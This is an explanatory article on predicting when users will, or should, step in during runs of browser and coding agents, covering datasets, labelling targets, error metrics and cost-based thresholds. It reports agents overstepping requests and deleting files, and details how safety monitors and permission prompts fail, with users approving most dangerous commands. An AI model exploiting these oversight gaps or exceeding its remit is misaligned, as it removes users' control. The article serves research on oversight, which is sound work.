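# Predicting When a Human Will Need to Take Over from an AI Agent

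## What does it mean to predict that a person will take over?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and other software carries them out. The actions may be clicks and typing in a browser, or commands and file edits on a developer's machine. After receiving an instruction, the agent repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it marks the task as finished. Agents make mistakes and guess at things the user never specified, so users watch them and sometimes pause them, correct them or do part of the work themselves. Intervention prediction is the attempt to identify in advance the points in a task where users will intervene, or where they should, so that the agent can stop and ask at those points and otherwise continue.

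### A shopping search

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to find running shoes under $100. The agent opens a shop's website, types "running shoes" into the search box and presses Enter. The results page shows shoes at every price. Without setting the price filter, the agent proposes to open the first result, a pair at $140. The user pauses the agent, sets the filter to $100 and lets it continue. The agent opens a pair at $85 and finishes.

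The whole attempt, from instruction to finish, is a run. Each action the agent proposes or executes is a step. The pause and the correction together are an intervention, which occurs at the step where the agent proposed to open the $140 pair.

The example is fictional, but overlooked price limits are among the reasons people step in, according to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 web runs that people completed together with an agent. The agent was a Chrome extension described in *CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025). Before each step, the extension highlights the part of the page it is about to act on, shows a short explanation, and waits for up to five seconds. If the user does nothing, the action runs. The user can instead pause or reject it and work on the page by hand. The extension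 records what the user does and translates it into the agent's own list of actions (click, hover, type, scroll, go to an address), so that when the user presses resume, the agent has a record of what changed. One intervention can therefore span several human steps.

A few human steps can greatly raise an agent's success rate. On 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the extension running on the model GPT-4o completed 48% alone and 95% with a person who took only 15.2% of the steps. Three of the paper's authors acted as users, so they knew the system unusually well. They often stepped in because the agent was repeating an invalid action or had done something plainly wrong, such as clicking the "Customers" tab while looking for an order.

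### The prediction task

Guo and colleagues state the problem as a yes-or-no classification at every step. At step t, the predictor estimates

p(yₜ = 1 | oₜ, âₜ, τₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is 1 if the person intervenes at step t and 0 if not, and the vertical bar means "given". The predictor has three inputs:

- oₜ is what the agent sees now. For a web agent this is a screenshot together with the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons, fields and labels.
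- âₜ is the action the agent proposes. The hat marks it as a proposal that has not yet run.
- τₜ₋₁ is the history, meaning every earlier observation and action in the run, the user's own actions included.

None of these is enough alone. In the shoe search, the results page looks ordinary, and so does opening the first result. The mistake is visible only to someone who also knows the instruction and can see from the history that nobody has set a filter. The formula does not list the instruction separately. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains small language models to watch over coding agents, lists it as a separate input alongside the history and the proposed action. Earlier corrections also seem to carry information. When Guo and colleagues removed the user's past actions from the input to the model Claude, the share of steps it classified correctly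 fell from 81.4% to 76.3%. This is plausible, since correcting the agent reveals something about what the person cares about.

Some predictors output a probability, and the developer chooses a threshold above which the system flags the step. Others, including the models that Guo and colleagues train, directly output one of two fixed answers: ask the user or continue.

The prediction has to be made after the agent proposes an action and before the action runs. This is hard because the best evidence about an action is its result, which doesn't exist yet. Waiting for the result can leave it too late to save the run. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7 and were past saving around step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. Monitors that read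 the runs in progress detected between 3.7% and 8.7% of the failures before it was too late.

In everyday use, people mostly correct an agent after it has finished. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected logs of almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is one user prompt and everything the agent does in response. Users objected after the agent had finished in about 46% of turns, and the agent stopped to ask for clarification in roughly 3%.

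### Three targets under one name

When researchers predict "intervention", they may be predicting any of at least three things: whether the user will step in, whether stepping in would help the task, or whether someone must stop the action to prevent harm. For example, when the agent proposed to open the $140 shoes, the user stepped in. This may not have helped the task much, since the agent might have noticed the price on the next page and turned back. Nobody needed to stop the action to prevent harm, because nobody loses anything when a product page opens. Since the answers can differ for the same step, a predictor trained on one set of labels can do badly on another.

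Guo and colleagues' formula is for predicting behaviour, specifically whether a person will step in. The labels come directly from the log, which shows whether the user took control at each step. They depend on the person watching as much as on the agent. For example, some participants asked for toothpaste without naming a brand. The agent did nothing wrong under that instruction, but the participants realised they had a preference only when they saw what it was choosing.

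Whether stepping in would help is a question about consequences, and it compares two futures of which only one takes place. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives it a formula, the intervention advantage:

A(hₜ) = E[U | intervene, hₜ] − E[U | continue, hₜ]

U is the value of the outcome for the task, E is the expected value, and hₜ is the history up to step t. Intervening is worthwhile when the difference is larger than the burden of intervening. A high chance of error is not enough to justify it. Opening the wrong file may be as likely as a more serious error, but the agent can simply close the file.

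Agents also repair some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a flight search in which the agent selects the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3 and types "SEA" into it at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5 and reopens the airline's site at step 8 to resume the search. A person who stepped in at step 4 would have saved a little time. The case for waiting is much weaker when an agent has already established which of two products fits the budget but keeps switching between their pages, because it gains no new information by going on. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) re-executes agents to observe what steering them at each step would change, and reports that the step containing the error is not necessarily the one at which steering helps most.

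Zhao and colleagues build this second target into their labels. For each candidate step, the annotator (a language model following human-written guidelines) must consider whether the problem threatens completion of the task, whether the agent has already begun to recover, and what concrete loss an intervention would prevent. Human reviewers then checked 2,252 candidate interventions and rejected 570, about a quarter. Many of those concerned imperfect actions the agent could recover from or problems it was already fixing. The labels are still judgments in hindsight, because a recorded run shows only what followed from the choice actually made. An "intervention" also need not involve a person, because their system can send a correction back to the agent. It pauses for a human only when the agent lacks information, permission or a preference that only the human can supply.

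A narrower aim is to predict when a person must step in to prevent harm. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that outputs "continue", "ask" or "stop" before each action. In every unsafe run, the paper marks the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm. Intervention is warranted only from the first of these steps to the last. Suppose the shoe-shopping agent may also buy. The risk becomes visible when it puts the $140 pair in the basket, placing the order breaks the limit, and cancelling can still prevent the harm until the shop ships the shoes. Flagging too early is also an error. In an example from the paper, a monitor that reacts as soon as personal data appears, at steps 1 and 2, would block a report that the agent was authorized to produce.

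*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in, which gives some indication of how far apart these targets are in practice. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), followed by a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) and changes beyond what they had asked for (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Part of that gap may be because agents seldom propose such commands.

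In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and the company replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They may have been careless because they were working in a test environment with no project of their own at stake, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automated check. Even so, a predictor trained to imitate these testers would learn to give no warning at the steps where a safety monitor should give one. A high score on one target is therefore weak evidence about performance on the others.

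### Counting right and wrong flags

The arithmetic is the same whichever target the labels represent. For example, in a run of 20 steps with 3 true interventions, a predictor might flag 4 steps, 2 of them correctly.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention steps | 2 hits | 1 miss | 3 |
| Routine steps | 2 false alarms | 15 correct silences | 17 |
| Total | 4 | 16 | 20 |

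Four rates follow from the table:

- Intervention recall is the share of true intervention steps that the predictor flags: 2/3, or 67%.
- Non-intervention accuracy is the share of routine steps at which it stays silent: 15/17, or 88%.
- Precision is the share of flags that were right: 2/4, or 50%.
- Step accuracy is the share of all steps that it classifies correctly: (2 + 15)/20 = 17/20, or 85%.

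A predictor that never flags anything also has a step accuracy of 17/20, because it gets all 17 routine steps right and all 3 interventions wrong. Its intervention recall is zero, and its precision is undefined because there are no flags. Step accuracy is the same for both predictors, even though a user would find them very different.

Published results show the same effect. In the test data of Guo and colleagues, 14.7% of all steps are intervention steps (the base rate). A rule that never asks the user gets 85.3% of steps right but catches no interventions, while a rule that asks at every step catches all of them but gets only 14.7% of steps right. The accuracy of never asking rises as interventions become rarer. Baumann and colleagues found interruptions in 4.5% of Claude Code turns, so a predictor that never predicted an interruption would be right on more than 95% of turns.

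The two kinds of error also affect the user differently. A false alarm interrupts the user needlessly, which in the shoe search means a few seconds of irritation. Developers can lose far more time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times after on-screen interruptions of 10 to 15 minutes for bug fixes and 30 to 60 minutes for architecture and security work. Frequent prompts may also make users pay less attention to the ones that matter. In the experiment with the dangerous command, Anthropic found that testers blocked it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

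A miss lets the agent's mistake go ahead, which may mean a wasted page load, an afternoon of rework or a deleted database, depending on the step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the false-alarm rate as the friction that remains for the user and the miss rate as the risk that remains.

Zhao and colleagues argue that misses matter more than false alarms for coding agents, because an agent can sometimes recognise a harmless false alarm and continue productively, whereas after a miss the flawed action runs. Their argument fits flags that go back to the agent. When a flag goes to a person who has turned to other work, it has already interrupted them by the time they see that it was unnecessary.

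## When do people step in, and is that when they should?

Predicting whether a user will step in requires records of users who did and users who did not. CowCorpus, a collection of 400 web runs from Guo and colleagues, provides such records. Anything unusual about the people in it, their tasks or their payment also affects the predictions of a model trained on it.

### Twenty people and a browser agent

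Guo and colleagues asked 20 people to complete 20 web tasks each with the CowPilot extension, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Ten tasks were the same for everyone and came from Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. These included finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000 and looking up how to request a police crash report. Participants chose the other ten themselves, on any website, but each task had to take more than one click. About 58% of these were searches for information, such as the price of Honda's latest SUV.

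All participants were between 20 and 30 years old. Eighteen reported using AI a few times a day, although their familiarity with agents spanned the full range of a seven-point scale. They earned 50 cents per task, or $10 for roughly 60 to 90 minutes. They could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the corpus may leave out some of the messier runs. The stakes were also low, since someone paid 50 cents to find a flight has less reason to check the dates than someone who plans to take it.

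Guo and colleagues report inconsistent figures for how many steps people took. Their totals are 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps, which would make the human share 35%. But their averages per run are 7.1 agent steps and 1.6 human steps on the shared tasks, and 6.1 and 0.9 on the self-chosen tasks. With 200 runs of each kind, this comes to about 2,640 agent steps and 500 human steps, a human share of 16%. The two agent counts are close, but the reported human total is almost three times the one calculated from the averages.

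The lower share probably better describes how much people did. Guo and colleagues also report the ratio of human to agent steps as 21.6% on shared tasks and 16.1% on self-chosen ones, close to the 23% and 15% that the averages imply. The earlier test of the same extension in *CowPilot* gave a similar human share, 15.2%. The larger total may include something the averages leave out, such as discarded attempts, but that is a guess.

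After the tasks, participants explained why they had stepped in. Guo and colleagues sort the explanations into three groups, without saying how common each was:

- Some interventions corrected an error. One agent chose a location filter from a menu before it had finished searching for the product, and others repeated an invalid action until the user broke the loop.
- Some concerned a preference that the agent had overlooked or the user had never stated.
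- In others, the user helped with a page that the agent could not handle, for example one with a captcha (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) or a layout that kept changing.

Some of these reasons for stepping in are easier to predict than others. A predictor can detect a loop from the agent's history and a captcha from the screen. An unstated preference appears in neither, but a predictor might learn that people tend to discover preferences when an agent is choosing among many similar products.

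Some participants also stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong, particularly when they were repeating a task after an earlier mistake. The corpus keeps only one attempt per task, so it may not include that mistake, and the predictor's input would then show only a person stopping an agent that seems to be doing fine.

### Four groups of users

Participants differed a good deal in how they used the agent. To describe the differences, Guo and colleagues computed four features for each person over all of that person's runs:

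- Intervention frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps.
- Intervention intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Normalized position is the average of t/T over all human steps, where t is the number of the step and T is the length of the run. Values near 1 mean that the person acted late.
- Handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent took at least one more step.

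In the shoe search from the previous section, six steps ran: the agent opened the shop, typed and pressed Enter, the user set the filter, and the agent opened the $85 pair and finished. The frequency is 1/6, the intensity 1/5, the position 4/6 and the handback rate 1. If the user had also done the last two steps by hand, the frequency would still be 1/6, but the intensity would rise to 3/3 and the position to 5/6, and the handback rate would fall to 0.

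Guo and colleagues then grouped the participants with k-means. This algorithm places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. With the number set to four, it produced these groups:

| Group | How often they step in | When | Do they hand control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
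| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Rarely, they tend to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | | |
| Collaborative | Selectively and briefly | Earlier | Nearly always |

Twenty people is a small sample to divide into four groups. K-means produces however many groups the researcher specifies, even if people vary smoothly from one extreme to the other. Guo and colleagues do not report testing their claim that the groups are distinct and stable, for example by repeating the clustering with some participants left out.

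Guo and colleagues describe the hands-off group as people who rarely intervene, but exclude it from their prediction experiments because it contains no interventions. Someone who never intervenes has no average position or handback rate, because both formulas would divide by zero. The researchers must have filled in some value, which can by itself put these people in a separate group.

Some of the groups may also be tiny. In explaining a weak result for the takeover group, Guo and colleagues report that the group has 131 steps, 11 of them interventions, while the hands-on group has 296 steps, 37 of them interventions. The average participant contributed about 132 agent steps, so if those counts cover all of each group's data, the takeover group is roughly one person and the hands-on group roughly two. The labels still usefully describe how somebody may work with an agent, but it would be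 premature to conclude that users in general fall into these four types.

There is much stronger evidence that people differ. Wu and colleagues asked their 203 developers how much autonomy they give coding agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Even for testing, where autonomy was most common, 12% of developers supervised the agent closely. Knowing who the user is would therefore help a predictor, but neither source explained the remaining 70% of the variation.

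### Interruptions in everyday coding

Usage logs from coding agents cover far more people than CowCorpus, but in less detail. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Use of automatic approval, which lets the agent act without asking first, also rose with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on fully in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

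Experienced users both trust the agent more and interrupt it more than newcomers do. Anthropic's explanation is that the two groups supervise it differently. Newcomers read each proposed action and can refuse it at the prompt, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, the same objection appears as a refusal at the offending step when approval prompts are on, and as an interruption some steps later, or not at all, when they are off.

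Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that Claude Code asks for approval by default, which steers newcomers towards that style of supervision. The people who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

How often people step in also depends on the agent's ability. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A predictor trained on the August sessions would have predicted too many interventions by December. The same concern applies to CowCorpus, since current agents no longer make many of GPT-4o's mistakes.

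Users also interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions into groups. In the largest group, 32% of the total, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Another 7% came from users who had received enough help to continue alone, 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. The last three groups make up nearly a fifth of interruptions, and in these the agent may have done nothing wrong. A predictor trained on all interruptions alike will be trained to predict these too, although a question from the agent would often help little at that moment.

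In logs that Baumann and colleagues independently collected from open-source developers, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and these rates stayed fairly stable over time. Baumann and colleagues also found that users interrupted more often than the agent stopped to ask for clarification, while Anthropic reports the opposite. The developers had opted into public logging and may not be typical, and the two teams may have counted questions differently.

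In their data, the base rate also depends heavily on what counts as stepping in. It is below 5% of turns, but rises to 50% if objections made after the agent has finished are included. Those later objections often concern something the agent did many steps earlier, so a researcher who wants to use them as labels must first work out which step the user was objecting to.

Wu and colleagues asked the developers they surveyed why they step in and when they would like the agent to check with them. The answers matched fairly well for misunderstandings. Among developers who had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous, compared with 40% of the others. The answers did not match for dangerous steps, since about 65% of developers wanted the agent to check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, but only about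 a third named a risky command or a forbidden file as a reason for stepping in. Wu and colleagues also found no significant link between stepping in over risky commands and wanting any particular kind of check-in. Past interventions may therefore be a reasonable guide to what users want in ordinary misunderstandings but a poor one for rare dangers.

### The dangerous commands people approve

In Anthropic's experiment, which placed one dangerous command in each tester's session, testers refused only 13.6% of the commands. Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to its classifier, a model that reviews actions in place of the user, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier had allowed. The classifier's block rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, but the testers' refusal rate fell.

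Anthropic was testing its own product, and it does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. That number matters because a rule that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier is clearly better than such a rule, since Anthropic found in an earlier evaluation on other data that it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it also missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions, which suggests that commands chosen to be clearly dangerous are easier to catch than the ones agents come up with themselves. Anthropic conceded that the classifier was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

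The 13.6% is not a general limit on human attention either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved actions one at a time stopped 142 of 238 such actions, or about 60%, slightly more than the roughly 54% stopped in a group with automated review. They still allowed most of the actions that the user had asked for.

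The two results are compatible. Yan's participants had judged examples of each kind of action beforehand, and more than a third of the actions they then reviewed were out of bounds, so they had good reason to keep reading the prompts. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, which is closer to everyday work. They also answered more prompts in a long session than Yan's participants did in the whole study.

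Yan's experiment also included a group who could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The agent went on to carry out 148 actions that exceeded the request, 133 of them after the participant had been asked and had approved, so people who want to be consulted evidently don't always consider their answers carefully.

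Approval rates in everyday use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through without reading, but most of the commands are probably safe, and a careful user would approve those too. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A plan describes the agent's proposed steps in ordinary language, and it comes when changing direction is still easy. People may well be better at judging a plan than a single command.

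Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when under pressure to deliver. Approvals given this way are weak evidence that the person agreed with the action.

Sometimes users are paying attention but lack the information they need to step in. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. A predictor with access to the script might recognise a danger that the user had no practical way to see.

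Being careful in general does not seem to stop developers from approving agents' actions without close review. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who did not. These figures are self-reported. Heavier users may also both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents.

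### Watching a student reason

In these studies, people generally step in too seldom, but people and models can also disagree in other ways. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared people with language models in a task where stepping in too soon is also a mistake. A small language model played a student reasoning through a problem. A teacher, either a person or a larger model, saw the reasoning 50 characters at a time and could at each point wait or write to the student. The teacher could send only one message, and the student then continued without further help.

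In the human part of the study, 50 participants each worked with six of 30 brain teasers, which need no special knowledge. Half the participants worked in the way just described. The other half read the student's whole attempt and learned whether the answer was right, then decided whether and where they would have stepped in. The study also tested the larger models in both conditions.

| | People | People told the outcome | Models | Models told the outcome |
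|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with an intervention | 74% | 79% | 94% | 71% |
| Average point of intervention, as a share of the student's reasoning | 74% | 63% | 24% | 57% |
| Interventions when the student would have been right anyway | 37% | 40% | 72% | 0% |

People intervened less often than the models and much later. Whether they should have depends on the purpose of intervening. If the aim is a correct answer, a teacher should step in when the student would otherwise fail, which happened on 24 of the 30 teasers. The reported rates imply that people caught about 83% of the failures and stayed silent on 63% of the successes, while the models caught nearly all the failures but stayed silent on only 28% of the successes. These estimates are rough because they give every teaser equal weight. They suggest that people were more selective, but a user who cared only about missed errors might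 reasonably prefer the models.

If the aim is learning, one reason to wait is that a student who finds the mistake unaided may learn more from it. In the paper's experiment, the models often gave away the solution, and their messages did not reliably help the student with new problems of the same kind. But the student was itself a language model, so the experiment cannot show how much a human learner would gain from the extra time. An agent booking a flight does not need to learn from struggling with the date menu. The reasons to wait in that case are that the agent may recover by itself and that interruptions take up the user's time.

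People also intervened for reasons other than a wrong answer. When they knew that the student would succeed, they still stepped in 40% of the time. Of those 12 interventions, 4 praised or confirmed the answer, and others pointed out a flawed step. When the models were given the outcome, they never stepped in on a successful attempt. Scoring based on the student's answers counts the people's 12 interventions as mistakes, although a good teacher might have done the same.

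### Whether a predictor should copy people

The best argument for training on observed interventions is that only the user knows some of the relevant facts, such as whether the brand of toothpaste matters, whether a $2,000 limit is flexible, or how much interruption is too much. Interventions reveal some of this without anyone having to ask, and they are easy to collect because users produce them while doing their own work. If an agent asked for input at exactly the points where its user would have stepped in, the user would not have to watch it work. Watching takes up most of the time. On the shared tasks in CowCorpus, the agent's steps took 93 seconds per run and the human steps took 24.

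People may step in at the wrong time because they tire, overlook things or lack information. They also differ in when they step in, so a model trained on everyone's interventions learns the habits of an average user, who may not resemble the person using the agent.

These weaknesses make the label for a routine step much less trustworthy than the label for an intervention, and the great majority of steps are routine. A user who steps in usually has a reason, even if it is only impatience, but a user may stay silent because the action was fine, because they were reading something else, or because they had turned the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled.

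Treating users' recorded interventions as the correct answers distorts a predictor's scores as well as its training. Suppose that 100 steps in a set of runs warranted an intervention, and that users stepped in at 40 of them and at 10 other steps. A predictor that flagged exactly the 100 right steps would match 40 of the 50 recorded interventions, for an intervention recall of 80%. Its precision would be only 40%, because 60 of its correct flags would count as false alarms. A predictor that missed the same problems as the users would score higher, even though it would protect them less.

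A developer could trust the recorded interventions and treat the silences as unknown, or label the steps in hindsight, once the run has ended and its result is available. Teo and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to expect that hindsight helps, at least when a model does the labelling. Across mathematics, debugging and brain teasers, messages from models that knew the outcome raised the student's accuracy by 30 percentage points where they intervened, compared with 20 points for messages from models that did not. They also turned right answers into wrong ones less often, in 1.2% of cases instead of 5.4%. Much of this advantage comes from knowing which attempts will fail, which a predictor working mid-run has to learn to estimate. Hindsight also does little for preferences, because an annotator who reads a finished run can see which toothpaste the agent bought but not whether the user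 minded.

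## Why does catching more interventions bring more false alarms?

When a system flags every step that scores above a threshold, lowering the threshold can only add flags. Some of the new flags fall on intervention steps, which raises intervention recall, and others fall on routine steps, which lowers non-intervention accuracy. This trade-off occurs because, in practice, some routine steps score higher than some intervention steps.

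### Thresholds and curves

Suppose a predictor gives each of 1,000 steps one of five scores, and 150 of those steps are intervention steps. The scores are accurate, meaning that 92% of the steps scored 0.92 are intervention steps, 45% of those scored 0.45 are, and so on. The numbers below are invented.

| Score | Intervention steps | Routine steps | Recall if the system flags this score and above | Non-intervention accuracy |
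|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 46 | 4 | 31% | 99.5% |
| 0.45 | 45 | 55 | 61% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 30 | 120 | 81% | 79% |
| 0.08 | 20 | 230 | 94% | 52% |
| 0.02 | 9 | 441 | 100% | 0% |

As the threshold for flagging a step is lowered, each additional intervention caught brings more false alarms. Lowering it from 0.92 to 0.45 catches 45 more interventions and adds 55 false alarms. Lowering it from 0.20 to 0.08 catches only 20 more and adds 230 false alarms.

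Statisticians plot such results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The horizontal axis shows the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus non-intervention accuracy, and the vertical axis shows recall. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the system flags nothing, and ends in the top right corner, where it flags everything. In the example, it climbs steeply to 61% recall at a false-alarm rate of 7%, then flattens. Flagging steps at random would produce a straight line between the two corners.

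The area under the curve measures how well the scores separate intervention steps from routine ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention step scores higher than a randomly chosen routine step. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) defines it the same way for medical risk models. Random scores give an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The area in the example is 0.87.

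Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve. Raising recall at the same false-alarm rate takes scores that separate the steps better. In *Failure as a Process*, the analysis of failed Terminal-Bench runs mentioned earlier, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) achieved this by telling the model more about the task. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginning of a run and asked whether the run could still be saved. When the model knew only the task's name, it recognised 18.2% of the runs that could not be saved. When it also had the task's main requirements, it recognised 28.8%, while its false-alarm rate on the early parts of successful runs stayed at 2–3%. The improvement was largest for errors that look wrong only to someone who knows the requirements. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements, but only from 38% to 42% for problems with the computing environment, which are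 visible in the agent's behaviour.

### Why the scores overlap

Two people might ask a shopping agent for toothpaste and be offered the same tube. One has a favourite brand and stops the agent, while the other doesn't mind. The predictor receives the same instruction, page and proposed action in both cases, so it must give both steps the same score. Whatever the threshold, it either flags both steps, raising a false alarm for the second person, or flags neither and misses the first person's intervention. A larger model would have the same problem, although information about past purchases might solve it.

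Differences between users have a similar effect. In Guo and colleagues' data, the takeover group intervened at 8.4% of steps and the hands-on group at 12.5%, though both groups are tiny. A predictor with no information about who is watching can only average over such differences.

Evidence of an error also tends to appear late. In the failed Terminal-Bench runs, the decisive error typically came by step 7, but the first visible sign of failure came only around step 16. In one run, the agent entered a command at step 2 to move into a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, so it would have looked ordinary to a predictor, and the agent assumed it had worked. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong folder before the first error message appeared at step 23.

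Operators also have less time to act than these figures suggest. The median gap between a run's decisive error and the point where it was past saving was only one step, even though half the runs were past saving by about step 12, which seems to leave five steps. In 39% of the runs, no step remained in which to recover. A minority stayed recoverable for much longer, including 239 runs for more than ten steps.

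Visible errors don't reliably show that a run will fail either. The same study found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error, and that error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But the agent responded to at least one signal before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. A predictor could learn to detect that response, but it would have to wait for the agent's next action, and by then the run may be past saving.

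The agents in this study ran on models from 2025 and completed between 19% and 45% of their tasks, so current agents probably fail less often and in different ways. In a later study of 47 coding runs, *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, close to the earlier study's step 7 in a median failed run of 27 steps. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, which would give a predictor more time. Seven of the runs showed no explicit sign of failure after the agent's first edit.

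### Choosing a threshold by cost

If the scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold depends only on what the two errors cost. Let p be the probability that a step is an intervention step, c_FA the cost of a false alarm and c_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging the step has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FA, because the flag is needless with probability 1 − p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × c_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

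p × c_miss > (1 − p) × c_FA

which rearranges to

p > c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the system should flag every step with a score above 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. In the invented example, this means flagging the top three scores, which leaves 29 misses and 179 false alarms. Counting each miss as 9 and each false alarm as 1, the total is 29 × 9 + 179 = 440. Flagging only the top two scores would give 590, and flagging the top four would give 490.

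*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general form of this rule. Under it, acting on the less likely possibility can be right. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate. Many classifiers use a default threshold of 0.5, which is correct only if both errors are equally harmful. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, describes this default as most likely not optimal for the task at hand (*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*).

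A correct flag takes up the user's time too. If answering takes one minute whether or not the question was necessary, and an uncaught mistake loses the user ten minutes, then catching the mistake saves nine minutes, so c_miss should be nine. The threshold is again 0.1, which is the time an interruption takes divided by the time an uncaught mistake loses. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset for a similar accounting error. It assigns a cost to turning down a good applicant but not to turning down a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

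Counting the time a person needs to recover from an interruption can considerably change when the system should ask a question. If a developer needs ten minutes to get back into a bug fix after an interruption, asking about a mistake that takes 20 minutes to repair is worthwhile only when the probability of the mistake is above 0.5. If the repair takes less than ten minutes, the system should never ask.

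The time a mistake wastes also varies from step to step, so a single threshold for a whole run is a simplification. Suppose an interruption takes one minute and two actions each have a 2% chance of being unwanted. If one opens a web page and the other deletes a folder that would take five hours to rebuild, the expected loss is well under a second for the page and six minutes for the folder, so the system should ask only about the folder.

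All of this requires scores that are accurate probabilities. Some classifiers rank examples well but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Elkan recommends choosing the threshold for these classifiers by testing different values on data.

### When interventions are rare

The share of flags that turn out to be right depends heavily on the base rate. Take a predictor with an intervention recall of 80% and a non-intervention accuracy of 90%, and let it check 1,000 steps:

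| Base rate | Interventions caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 118 | 85 | 58% |
| 4.5% | 36 | 96 | 27% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The first rate comes from Guo and colleagues' test data. The second is roughly how often users interrupted Claude Code in Baumann and colleagues' logs, although that rate is per turn rather than per step. Precision falls because there are more routine steps to raise false alarms and fewer interventions to catch. To regain 58% precision at a base rate of 1%, the predictor would need a non-intervention accuracy of about 99.4%. This is one reason to pass flagged steps through a second, slower check before interrupting anyone.

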